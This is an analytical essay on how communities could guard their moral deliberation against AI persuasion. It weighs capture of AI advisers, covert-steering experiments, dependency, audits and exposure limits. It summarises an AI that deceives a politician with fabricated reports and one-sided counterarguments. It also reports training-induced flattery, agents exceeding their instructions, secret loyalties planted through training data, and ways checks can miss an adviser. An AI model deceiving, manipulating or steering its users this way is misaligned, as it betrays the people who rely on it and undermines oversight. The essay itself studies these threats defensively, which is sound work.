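A community could measure how diverse its AI advisers are by giving them all the same set of letters known to be manipulative or honest, then counting how often they fail together. Comparing advisers only in pairs can understate how often they all fail. Chen tested 67 models on 330 math problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. With so few problems, the exact figure is uncertain. The test should also include letters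 written by attackers, since advisers that make different random errors may still fall for the same trick.

Moral arguments can't be checked against known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial test that doesn't need them. They show a model a statement and its opposite separately. If two models accept both, they share at least one error, whichever statement is true. Testers could give advisers one skillful argument for a moral claim and another against it, and see which advisers endorse both conclusions. The test would miss advisers that consistently take the same wrong side, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that models trained to be consistent may almost never fail it while still sharing many errors.

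Finally, some people could deliberate without AI. Their errors would not be fully independent of the models' errors, because the models learned from human writing. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, forecasters on a prediction site tended to err on the same kinds of questions as later AI models, though the comparison covered only five subject areas. But people seem to differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to four to six independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models are.

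A group of people who went without the shared adviser could also serve as a comparison. If the group were 400 people chosen at random, a 10-point difference between the share of them who held some view and the share of everyone else who did would be too large to be due to chance. The difference would not show which side was right. The 400 would have to give up the adviser's protection and avoid taking their opinions from its users, which would get harder the longer the comparison lasted.

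## Can the defensive AI itself be captured, or make its users dependent?

A defensive AI is *captured* when it comes to serve the aims of its owner, an intruder or itself instead of its user's. It can protect its user only if she lets it read her messages, learn her weaknesses and influence what she sees. The Far Horizon Trust has to get a letter past the retired teacher's adviser before it can persuade her. Anyone who controlled the adviser wouldn't have to get past it, because it already ranks her letters, summarizes the long ones and supplies the objections.

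An online essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, imagines how this might look to a busy politician. Her AI tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. An AI fabricates a think tank report finding that his foreign policy advice has been consistently bad. She gets angry emails about an issue he told her to ignore, but only some come from real constituents. When she asks the AI for evidence on his side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available.

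Asking for the other side, the usual remedy for a one-sided message, makes things worse here. In the earlier example, six strong considerations in favor of future people raised the teacher's odds to 64 to 1. If her adviser answers with six weak ones that each lower the odds by a factor of only 1.1, she still ends at about 36 to 1, or 97% confidence, and she also believes she has heard both sides.

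The politician has reason to trust the AI. She once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The essay mainly argues that trusting such an AI is usually in her interest, so she has no special reason to check this claim rather than the hundreds of surprising ones that turned out to be true. Politicians who checked everything would fall behind those who didn't. The essay assumes that the AI is trying to deceive people and that its developers have taken no precautions. Even then, it predicts that the AI would make people believe something slightly crazy, not that 1 + 1 = 3.

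### Routes to capture

The most obvious way to capture a defensive AI is through the company that owns it. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the system's instructions. People noticed at once because the remarks were so out of place, but an owner could steer users more subtly, either to promote policies that suit the company or to make money. Salvi and colleagues, for example, told a shopping chatbot to promote sponsored books and hide that it was doing so.

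A government can pressure the owner of a defensive AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A company that annoys its users may lose them to a competitor, but a government can impose the same rule on every competitor and forbid the companies to discuss it.

Outsiders may be able to capture a defensive AI without anyone's cooperation. An AI adviser that searches the web can pick up whatever an attacker has planted there, and political campaigns are already trying to change what chatbots say about them. An attacker could also tamper with the training data, and the essay about the politician mentions that foreign governments might do this to give a model a secret loyalty.

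An AI can learn to flatter its users without any attacker. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that both human raters and the automated systems that stand in for them sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer higher than a correct one. An adviser trained this way might tell the teacher that her favorite letter is sound because she hopes it is. But *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that telling two AI agents about an anti-immigration belief barely changed their statistical estimates, while the estimates of human researchers who held such beliefs shifted in the expected direction, so an AI might flatter its user in conversation without skewing her calculations.

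Finally, an adviser could have aims that its developers never intended. There is good evidence that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had switched off some safety filters for the test, and the agents were trying to solve a puzzle, not to change anyone's values. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how likely an adviser is to act against its user.

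### Eight weeks of covert steering

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company could achieve by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight more weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

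In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

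Velez and colleagues estimated how participants would have voted on a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert steering shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert steering had a barely statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

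Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to steer never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the argument also had little effect among people who received it because of their assignment, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

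People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly, because arguing more often or more forcefully would drive users away.

This is reassuring about elections but much less so about advisers. Part of the gap between 1 and 21 comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the time they measured its effect. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the covert argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open effect. That comparison was not randomized, so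 it is only suggestive.

More importantly, the steered chatbot could influence people only when the subject came up. The teacher consults her adviser about future generations every week, so a captured adviser would have ample opportunity to steer her. In a side experiment closer to her situation, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favorably or to be balanced. The favorable version moved people 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as far as the eight weeks of steering, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The main experiment also used deliberately restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion, and its participants knew they were in a study.

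### The experts who went along

People are much easier to steer when they are working with an AI on a decision they have to make. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference (methods for working out what causes what) a data analysis to do with an AI agent. The analysis was meant to help a fictional farming cooperative decide whether to expand or end an advice service for its farms. Each specialist had to make four choices, such as how to measure productivity, and each choice had two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know it had been assigned a side.

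Participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. That is the rate we would see if the agent's preference decided about 72% of the choices and had no influence on the rest. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Someone who controls the small steps of an analysis may therefore be able to influence its conclusion without arguing for it.

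Few participants seem to have realized how much they had deferred. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, adds that nobody suspected the agent had been assigned a position. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

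In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no view yet. This may be the main reason the results differed from those of the covert experiment, in which the chatbot argued against opinions people already held. Someone just starting to think about a moral question is more like the analysts. However, the analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent's assigned options were also reasonable, so the study doesn't show that people would have followed it into an obvious mistake.

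Following the agent may even have been sensible. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to work without AI, so the AI may not explain the whole difference. Even if the agent does help people avoid errors, that is no reason to follow its preference between two defensible options, though people who trust it to catch errors can easily start trusting its preferences too.

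An agent can do this to its user even if no one has captured it. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

### Why people lower their guard

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that fluent and helpful AI systems may evade the checks people normally apply to what others tell them. He builds on Dan Sperber and colleagues' proposal that people constantly monitor what they hear for reasons to doubt it, and provisionally accept it if they find none. This works well with other people because some signs of trustworthiness take effort to produce. Someone who speaks fluently about a complicated subject has usually thought about it, and someone who spends an hour on your problem probably cares about you.

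An AI produces the same signs with almost no effort. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because the system really is fluent and helpful, but the user can infer much less from these signs than if they came from a person. People have learned to discount advertising slogans because they can see that slogans are easy to produce and that the advertiser wants to sell something. But an assistant's attention looks as if it takes effort, and the assistant has no visible motive.

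He describes four ways this could weaken a user's defenses. Fluent statements feel truer, even to people who know better. A warm, apparently competent system seems like a trustworthy expert, although it has nothing at stake. People may stop evaluating arguments because they can ask the AI to do it. And flattery produced by training lacks the telltale signs of a person trying to please.

Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis. He expects people to be more careful when someone has warned them, the stakes are high, they know the subject well, or they compare the AI with other sources. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice problems, and are better at finding reasons for what they already believe. The Anthropic study fits parts of this. According to the Chinese report, neither research experience nor education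 reliably protected the analysts, but they were new to farming, so they are a poor test of whether deep knowledge of a subject helps. The covert experiment fits less well, because its participants noticed some of the bias.

His argument leaves out deliberate manipulation, but it helps explain why capturing a defensive AI would be so valuable. An adviser can earn users' trust over years of being helpful, and whoever takes control of it gains that trust.

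### Attachment and lost skill

A user who distrusts her AI adviser can stop using it, unless she has become too attached to it or too unskilled to manage without it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined attachment. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of the model Llama 3.1 70B to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, personal stories and signs of interest in the user.

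In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But people became sadder about parting from the AI over the weeks, and more so with the warm versions. The warm versions also left them more interested in having an AI companion in future. People didn't find the warm versions more helpful, and a month of talking to them didn't measurably improve emotional or social health. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also reports that emotional support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose the support.

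About 23% of the participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. Some people would show that pattern by chance, so the comparison between randomized groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. The effect is modest, and an adviser that checks letters may inspire less attachment than one that asks about its user's day. But moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of warmth. Developers who train a model on reactions to single conversations will tend to make it warm, because they don't see how users respond over many conversations.

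The evidence on lost skill is thinner. In the month-long experiment by Rani and colleagues, people got worse at spotting fake news on their own after practicing with AI help. Maynard cites a survey of 666 people in which heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but points out that people who think less critically may use AI more. Computer help can also interfere with skills people still have. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment with 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

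It also describes a study in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. Most of the students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it. If experience only makes people more confident that they are judging independently, the teacher can't tell by introspection how much she relies on her adviser.

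### The dispute over domination

Philosophers have debated whether a personal AI adviser can be designed to be safe from capture. Benjamin Lang proposed AI advisers that learn one person's values and aspirations and reason with her about them. Matthieu Queloz objected that Lang had neglected the worst outcome, which is that powerful people could use such advisers to manipulate everyone else. Following the political theorist Judith Shklar, Queloz holds that a liberal society should put preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good.

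Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers that a properly built adviser would have a "single intake valve". Once paired with its user, it would take in information only from her, so third parties could not influence it directly. The designers would still have to build in basic commitments, including rules of logic, standards of evidence and a theory of how people's values change.

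This would keep out planted web pages, but it would also prevent the adviser from looking up the Far Horizon Trust's study or checking its accounts. The trust could still influence the adviser by persuading the teacher and letting her pass on her new beliefs. The adviser's built-in theory of changing values determines whether it treats her sudden concern for future people as growth or as a lapse, so a designer could steer her with little more than that theory.

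Queloz's second objection concerns the adviser's memory. In an argument about what the teacher really values, the adviser could tell her that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and she would find that hard to resist. Lang agrees, but thinks she should find it hard to resist. If 30 close friends and relatives told her the same thing, or she found the pattern in her own diary, she ought to take it seriously.

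Lang is right about honest evidence. But 30 friends can contradict one another, and she can read the whole diary, whereas the adviser selects the 132 occasions from thousands of conversations, and she may not know about the 140 on the other side. His comparison holds only if she can search those conversations without the adviser's help.

Queloz also worries that personal advisers would turn political problems into matters of self-improvement. Lang replies that this depends on the user, since an adviser would help someone with political aims pursue them. He accepts that preventing domination should come before helping people fulfill their aspirations, and that the public should be able to challenge the norms advisers follow. He also concedes that it would be difficult to verify that a company had followed his design. Most of their remaining disagreement is about that difficulty.

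### Testing the safeguards

The law could impose a duty of loyalty on companies that provide AI advisers, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. It could forbid them to take money from anyone who wants to influence their users, and let users sue. This would be most useful against commercial capture. But the agent in the Anthropic study told no lies and recommended only defensible options, so a court examining its advice would have found nothing wrong. The proof was in its hidden instructions, which users would need a right to see. Such a law would also do little to prevent capture by the government that enforces it.

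The teacher would have more protection if she ran her own fixed copy of the adviser on her computer, because nobody else could change its instructions or read what it stored about her. She would still depend on whoever trained it, and any hidden loyalty or tendency to flatter that came from training would remain in her copy. She would also have to decide whether to install each update, which might fix a weakness or introduce one.

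Outside auditors could test advisers on everyone's behalf. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could look for changes in its answers to the same questions. If an adviser pushed a subject in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, as theirs did, an auditor who ran 100 conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. But if it steered only one user in 10,000, an auditor with 100 randomly chosen test accounts would have about a 1% chance of including a target. Audits are therefore much better at detecting attempts to sway the whole public than one aimed at the teacher.

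Auditors also need a standard of comparison, because a consistent preference doesn't prove that an adviser has been captured. An agent with no assigned side still made the same choices in 91% of runs. Auditors can compare an adviser with an earlier version, but on moral questions they have no neutral adviser to use as a standard.

The essay about the politician argues that having a second AI adviser check the first probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the second might not try to expose the first or might never see the relevant messages. If it did object, the politician might give up on finding the answer, dismiss the dispute as an ordinary mistake, or trust whichever AI she preferred. The second adviser should at least come from a different company, preferably in a different country, since a government could capture both products if they were under its control. They may also share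 weaknesses that let one attack fool both.

Practice without AI protects the user's own judgment. The teacher could write down her view of a letter before asking her adviser about it. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's assessment first or make the best case for every option. They didn't test either idea, and a captured adviser would do the second badly. If people make many more serious errors without AI, she should practice on letters where a mistake would do little harm.

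### Who checks the checker?

Each of these safeguards relies on somebody else. If the teacher needs a second adviser because she can't be sure of the first, she seems to need a third to check the second, and so on. More checkers make it less likely that someone has captured them all, but she would still have to decide which to believe if they disagreed.

She can stop the regress by asking the checker for something she can verify. If a second adviser points to a paragraph that the first left out of its summary of a letter, she can check the letter herself instead of trusting the second adviser's verdict. Even a captured checker can be useful, provided it is controlled by someone else and has some reason to expose the first adviser. The method fails where she can't judge the evidence, as with a subtle flaw in a moral argument.

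She can also check a sample herself. Suppose a captured adviser misrepresents one letter in 50, and each month she rolls dice to choose five letters to read in full. Her chance of reading a misrepresented letter is about 10% in the first month and 91% within two years. If she has lost so much skill that she recognizes only one misrepresentation in five, her chance of catching the adviser within two years falls to 38%.

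Sampling works against an adviser that keeps steering her, and repeated steering is the more likely way to change someone's values over many years. But sampling would almost certainly miss an adviser that stayed honest until it had one important lie to tell, like the politician's. To catch an adviser that misrepresented only the letter that persuaded her to change her will, she would have to read the letter herself and discuss it with someone who doesn't use the adviser.

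## How could people limit their exposure to dangerous arguments during a long reflection?

Filters and advisers depend on judging whether an argument is manipulative, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for moral arguments. An *exposure limit* is a rule that restricts which messages reach a deliberator, in what form, at what rate, or from whom. It can apply to sound and manipulative arguments alike, so it can help even when nobody can tell them apart.

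*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats*, an essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains why people might need to limit their exposure to dangerous arguments during a long reflection. It defines a *trap* as a value system that is both viral and bad. A value system is viral for someone if merely considering it gives her a better than even chance of adopting it permanently, and bad if it is at most 1% as good as the values she would reach through perfect reflection. People have to consider many value systems to find a good one, so they seem to have a duty to listen to new ones, but they must also avoid even considering a trap. The researcher expects the best ideas to be viral too, so avoiding all viral ideas would not solve the problem.

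Nobody has shown that traps exist. The essay cites the spread of Christianity and Islam as evidence that value systems can be viral, but billions of people have considered one of these religions without converting, and many believers have left. The better argument is that AI systems could test ideas on simulated readers and find some that are far more viral than any in history. Limiting exposure could also help against ordinary optimized persuasion, such as the Far Horizon Trust's letter.

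### Five things to restrict

| What the rule restricts | Example | What would still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may speak | The teacher reads moral arguments only from people she has met | A stranger's optimized argument, repeated by an honest friend |
| How much they may say | One message every four minutes, with a break after an hour | A slight slant that continues for years |
| The form of the message | Plain text, which a second AI has rewritten | A one-sided argument in which every statement is true |
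| When people hear it or act on it | No change to a will until six months after reading a new argument | A mistaken belief that lasts longer than six months |
| How many people hear it first | 100 volunteers read an argument before anyone else does | An effect that appears only after the trial ends |

Some evidence supports limiting the amount of argument people are exposed to. When researchers held an AI to human speed and length, it went from being more persuasive than coached debaters to being equally persuasive.

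A company testing a very persuasive new model could use several of these limits at once. It could start by letting a few employees talk to the model only by text, and add images, sound and video later. The employees could work in pairs, with one of them approving each reply before the other saw it. They would have no power over the company's other systems, so the model could achieve little by persuading them.

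### Postponing the hard questions

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano worries that people will come to hold whatever values help them win elections, make money or fight wars. He would have AI systems protect people while competing on their behalf, so that people could work out what they want at their own pace and reach conclusions that don't depend on who is winning. He prefers this to pausing the competition, which would mean halting any economic development that could give someone an advantage.

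This fits his suggestion to Dai that people put off most moral deliberation until a safer time, use carefully chosen material for any new moral thinking before then, and have their AI systems disregard untrusted material as evidence about what is good. The teacher could still read a stranger's letter, but her AI would not revise its estimate of her considered values because the letter had impressed her.

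Persuasion makes it hard to separate deliberation from competition, because the conversations people learn from also let them manipulate each other. Christiano suggests that groups could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They might find it hard to trust each other when they met again, since any of them could have become hostile in the meantime.

He is more worried that people won't wait at all. They may keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them. Postponing some moral questions also means answering them by default. If a society puts off deciding how to treat animals, for example, its farms keep treating them as before.

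People who postpone dangerous arguments also assume that a safer time will come. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai writes that plausible philosophical arguments easily mislead people, and he counts this among the human flaws that will take a long time to fix. He thinks humanity won't be secure until it has largely fixed them. If he is right, people will have to start deliberating before they are safe, because they need deliberation to fix these flaws.

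### Rewriting messages

A second AI could rewrite each message before anyone reads it, keeping the meaning but removing the style and rhetoric. It could be a weaker model, which would be less likely to have dangerous persuasive skills. It could also rewrite the reader's replies so the persuader would learn less about her personality.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) discusses paraphrasing as a way to protect a company's employees from its own AI. It predicts that paraphrasing will work best against influence that depends on presentation and will do very little against deception, offers of reward or rational persuasion, which work through a message's content.

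A faithful paraphrase of the trust's letter would remove its insult to "short-sighted" people and its warm tone. It would keep the misleading figure of 100 and the three true arguments, and it would still lack counterarguments. In the experiments on AI persuasion, the number of factual claims accounted for most of the differences in effect, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve those claims. Developers would also have to avoid training the persuading AI on readers' reactions to the rewritten text, since that would teach it to persuade in ways that still work after rewriting.

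Rewriting can also weaken a good argument. The diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* helped turn people against the slave trade because it made them see what "several hundred people in crowded conditions" meant. A rewriting AI would replace the diagram with a phrase like that.

The most extreme restriction on form would let people learn something about an argument without seeing it. One proposal, from the essay on memetic threats, is to use a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing why. Someone could prove that a new value system has a property everyone wants without revealing the system itself. But this only works for properties that can be defined precisely enough for a mathematical proof, and few moral properties can be defined that precisely.

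### Arguments in small pieces

A community could also split an argument into pieces too small to corrupt anyone. Christiano proposed this in *Universality and security amplification*, as part of a plan to train AI systems using many human-like reasoners working together. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a reasoner stop cooperating, such as an argument for sabotaging the project. Ten copies of the same person would not help, because an argument that corrupts one would corrupt all ten.

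His solution assumes that attacks have some minimum complexity. The group keeps dividing a question into simpler ones until each is simpler than the simplest attack. Each member answers one of these, and others combine the answers without seeing the whole question. For example, someone might have to say when an event happened without knowing whether the group was asking about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu.

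Christiano measures a message's complexity by how unlikely a random process would be to produce it. He would feel unsafe if readers could see 10³⁰ different messages, but fairly safe if they could only ever see 10⁸ (100 million), partly because people could check that many. One person checking a message every 30 seconds would get through about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would get through 2 million. He guesses that a team would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often by choosing suspicious messages as by choosing at random, so a modest team could do the equivalent of checking 100 million.

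Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, estimates that these limits correspond to between 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. At ten words each, the 8,000-word message to the teacher would become 800 pieces. He explains that if readers saw more, an attack that corrupted one of them could spread to the others.

The research organization Ought (2020) tested a much milder version. It wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews, and showed each participant only one step of an argument. People who saw only the final claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, but evaluations that combined judgments of separate steps did better. The analysis was exploratory, and a claim about a movie review is much easier to check than one about what people owe to future generations.

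People lose a lot of understanding when an argument is split among them. Christiano concedes that people translate a sentence worse if none of them sees all of it, and that a group that kept dividing the task might end up able to say only "consult a dictionary". Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that people would also lose their grasp of what someone means and wants. They can use much of this knowledge only when they see a whole request in context, and they can't write it down as rules. If they saw only small pieces, they would take words too literally without noticing. For example, if the teacher asked what she owed her nieces, one reader might look for unpaid loans.

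Christiano hopes such a group could learn to use outside experts safely. Dai replies that this only moves the problem, because an attack could corrupt experts who are given large pieces, and experts who are given small ones won't provide all the knowledge the group needs.

Splitting an argument among readers also poses a problem for moral arguments, because people often reject these for their monstrous conclusions even when they can't find the faulty step. Readers who each saw only one step would have no reason to object. If an argument has 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are right, yet nearly every reader could reasonably approve their own step. Reading in small pieces therefore suits checking citations, calculations and logic, but somebody still has to judge the whole argument.

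### Limits people already use

Courts have long restricted what jurors may hear. *Sequestered* jurors stay together, usually in a hotel, while officers keep news and strangers away from them. Sequestration is rare, expensive and unpopular, according to Welty's *Jury Sequestration*. Sequestering the jury in O.J. Simpson's murder trial cost nearly $3 million, and the jurors revolted over the restrictions. The National Center for State Courts advises judges to use sequestration only in the most serious cases and as briefly as possible.

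New York used to require deliberating jurors to be sequestered in every criminal case. In 1995 it began letting judges send them home overnight, except in trials for the most serious felonies. Lippman's *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials* found that the predicted rise in mistrials did not occur. The state saved more than $1.85 million, and people who couldn't stay away from home for family or religious reasons were able to serve. This suggests that isolation had added little protection in ordinary cases. However, outside influence leads to a mistrial only if somebody notices it, and nobody was running an optimized campaign to influence these juries.

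Isolation also increases members' influence on one another. The Simpson jurors reached a verdict in less than four hours after a months-long trial. Jury expert Thomas Munsterman told the Los Angeles Times in 1995 that they had really begun deliberating long before. They had obeyed the rule against discussing the case, but living together had let them sense one another's reactions to the evidence.

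Blind review limits what readers know about the speaker. At a computer science conference in 2017, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues assigned each paper to two reviewers who knew the authors' names and two who did not. Those who knew the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from leading universities. But hiding the source also hides the sender's motives, which matter when the sender could argue equally well for any conclusion. The teacher could read a letter without knowing who sent it, write down what she thinks, and then learn who sent it before deciding anything.

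Cooling-off periods restrict when a decision takes effect. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most purchases they make online or on the doorstep. This only helps people who change their minds within two weeks. The effect of a conversation with an AI seems to take months to fade, so a moral decision needs a much longer delay.

Citizens' assemblies present balanced information to a small audience. In Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, 99 people chosen largely at random spent five weekends on abortion law. They heard from experts and from campaigners on both sides, and 64% recommended allowing abortion for any reason. In 2018, 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. A small group can therefore reach conclusions that the public will accept, though this doesn't show that the conclusions are right. The organizers could find speakers easily because the debate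 was decades old. A new moral argument may have no established opponents to invite, and whoever writes the briefing has to decide what counts as balance.

### A staged panel

Suppose that a community of 100,000 people receives a long new argument from the Far Horizon Trust and wants to test it before everyone reads it. It could proceed as follows:

1. The community recruits 200 volunteers who have no say over whether to release the argument. They rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, with its conclusion and with a dozen unrelated moral claims.
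2. A lottery selects 100 of them to read the argument, without talking to its author or to each other. The other 100 don't read it.
3. Each reader fills in a form with 11 questions and five possible answers to each. The questions ask, for example, which premise was most convincing and how willing the reader would be to hear a rebuttal.
4. The readers then see the best rebuttals anyone can write, and learn how the author produced the argument and how many drafts were involved. They say whether they still endorse any change of mind.
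5. After six months, all 200 volunteers rate the claims again. A board that has seen the results but not the argument decides whether to release it to another 1,000 people, with a comparison group of the same size. After six more months, the board decides whether to release it to everyone.

The board members don't read the argument because anyone it convinced would want to release it. The forms are short because a convinced reader might use a long report to pass the argument on. There are about 49 million ways to complete the form, fewer than the 100 million possible messages that Christiano thinks are fairly safe.

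If changes in individual ratings over six months have a standard deviation of 20 points, the first comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 8 points. A large shift alone would not prove manipulation, but it would be more worrying if readers' views also moved on unrelated questions, if they no longer wanted to hear rebuttals, or if they withdrew their endorsement after learning about the drafts.

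The second stage helps detect rare effects. Suppose the argument turns one reader in 1,000 into a fanatic, or 100 people in the whole community. The first panel would have only a 10% chance of including one, but the group of 1,000 would have a 63% chance.

It also helps catch slow effects. If the argument moved people by half a point a month, they would have moved 3 points after six months. The first panel would detect that shift about 18% of the time, and the larger second stage about 92% of the time. If nobody noticed, readers could have moved 30 points after five years.

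Neither stage would catch an effect that had not yet begun. The trust could first send an argument that people's special concern for those close to them is only a bias. Readers might accept this and change nothing else. Two years later, the trust could send a second argument, for leaving everything to future people, that persuades only those who accepted the first. If the second panel were new volunteers who hadn't read the first argument, both arguments would pass, and the combination would affect the whole community.

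The community could test new arguments on people who had read the earlier ones, but it couldn't test every combination, since 100 arguments form 4,950 pairs. It could also retest the first panel of readers every year and ask some volunteers to avoid the argument for decades. That might reveal a delayed effect while there were still people who hadn't read the argument and could judge the effect, though by then most of the community would have read it.

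### What isolation does to people

People who read only screened arguments might become easy to mislead if the screening failed. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a similar concern about whole societies. Engineering rewards clear thinking, and ideas that help people survive tend to spread, but a long reflection with little war and no expansion into space would weaken both pressures. Christiano shares some of this worry because he thinks competition now checks people's reasoning.

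One could reply that survival is a poor test of moral beliefs, since a belief that helps a country win wars may be false, and may even justify the wars. People could also practice evaluating dangerous arguments without full exposure, for instance by working with weakened versions, as in inoculation, or by judging old propaganda whose origins historians know.

The beliefs and reasoning standards of closed groups may also drift. In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai suggests that good standards of reasoning spread largely because societies that adopted them conquered others or became rich. He also thinks people hold beliefs partly as signals, so beliefs can change at random, as fashions do. He sees nothing that would reliably correct this without competition. Christiano answers that there is little evidence of permanent decline. Neither has data that could settle the question, but Dai guesses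 that failures of deliberation will reduce the future's potential value by more than half, while Christiano guesses about 20%.

Several groups could deliberate under different limits and compare their results. In a hypothetical from the essay on memetic threats, 100 groups deliberate in parallel, each under a different design, and only ten arrive at good values. Those ten might still get most of what they wanted by trading with the other 90, with each group conceding what it cared about least. This would work only if the other 90 were willing to trade.

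### Who controls the limits

Whoever decides which arguments can circulate has a great deal of power, and a long reflection might need such gatekeepers for centuries. In an article excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson argues that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse, and that preventing them would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war.

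In his replies to Dai, Ord says he would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy, and calls the idea that a long reflection would ban all change a straw man. He would also be cautious about giving the reflection a formal structure, because that could make it more likely to get stuck in a trap. He expects traps to work slowly enough that people can learn about them and avoid them, whereas the staged panel works best against arguments that act quickly.

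Rivals may also refuse to comply. If one group holds back its arguments for a year of testing and another does not, the second group's views will spread first. This is mainly a problem for limits on speakers, because listeners can set their own limits. The teacher can decide to wait six months before changing her will, whatever the trust does. For limits that need cooperation, Christiano suggests that groups may want to agree relatively early if they increasingly suspect someone of manipulating the social contract to gain power.

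### Keeping a limit reversible

Temporary rules can last a long time. The British prime minister Robert Peel revived the income tax in 1842, intending it to last three years. It still expires every April, and Parliament renews it each year. An expiry date forces people to reconsider a limit, but it won't end one that has become familiar or useful to those in power.

To keep a limit on dangerous arguments reversible, a community could store every withheld argument unaltered, with a public record of the reasons for withholding it, so that later generations could release it. It could let some people live outside the limit and report on what they learned. It could also guarantee a decision by a fixed date on any argument against the limit itself, because the people enforcing the limit could otherwise delay that decision forever.

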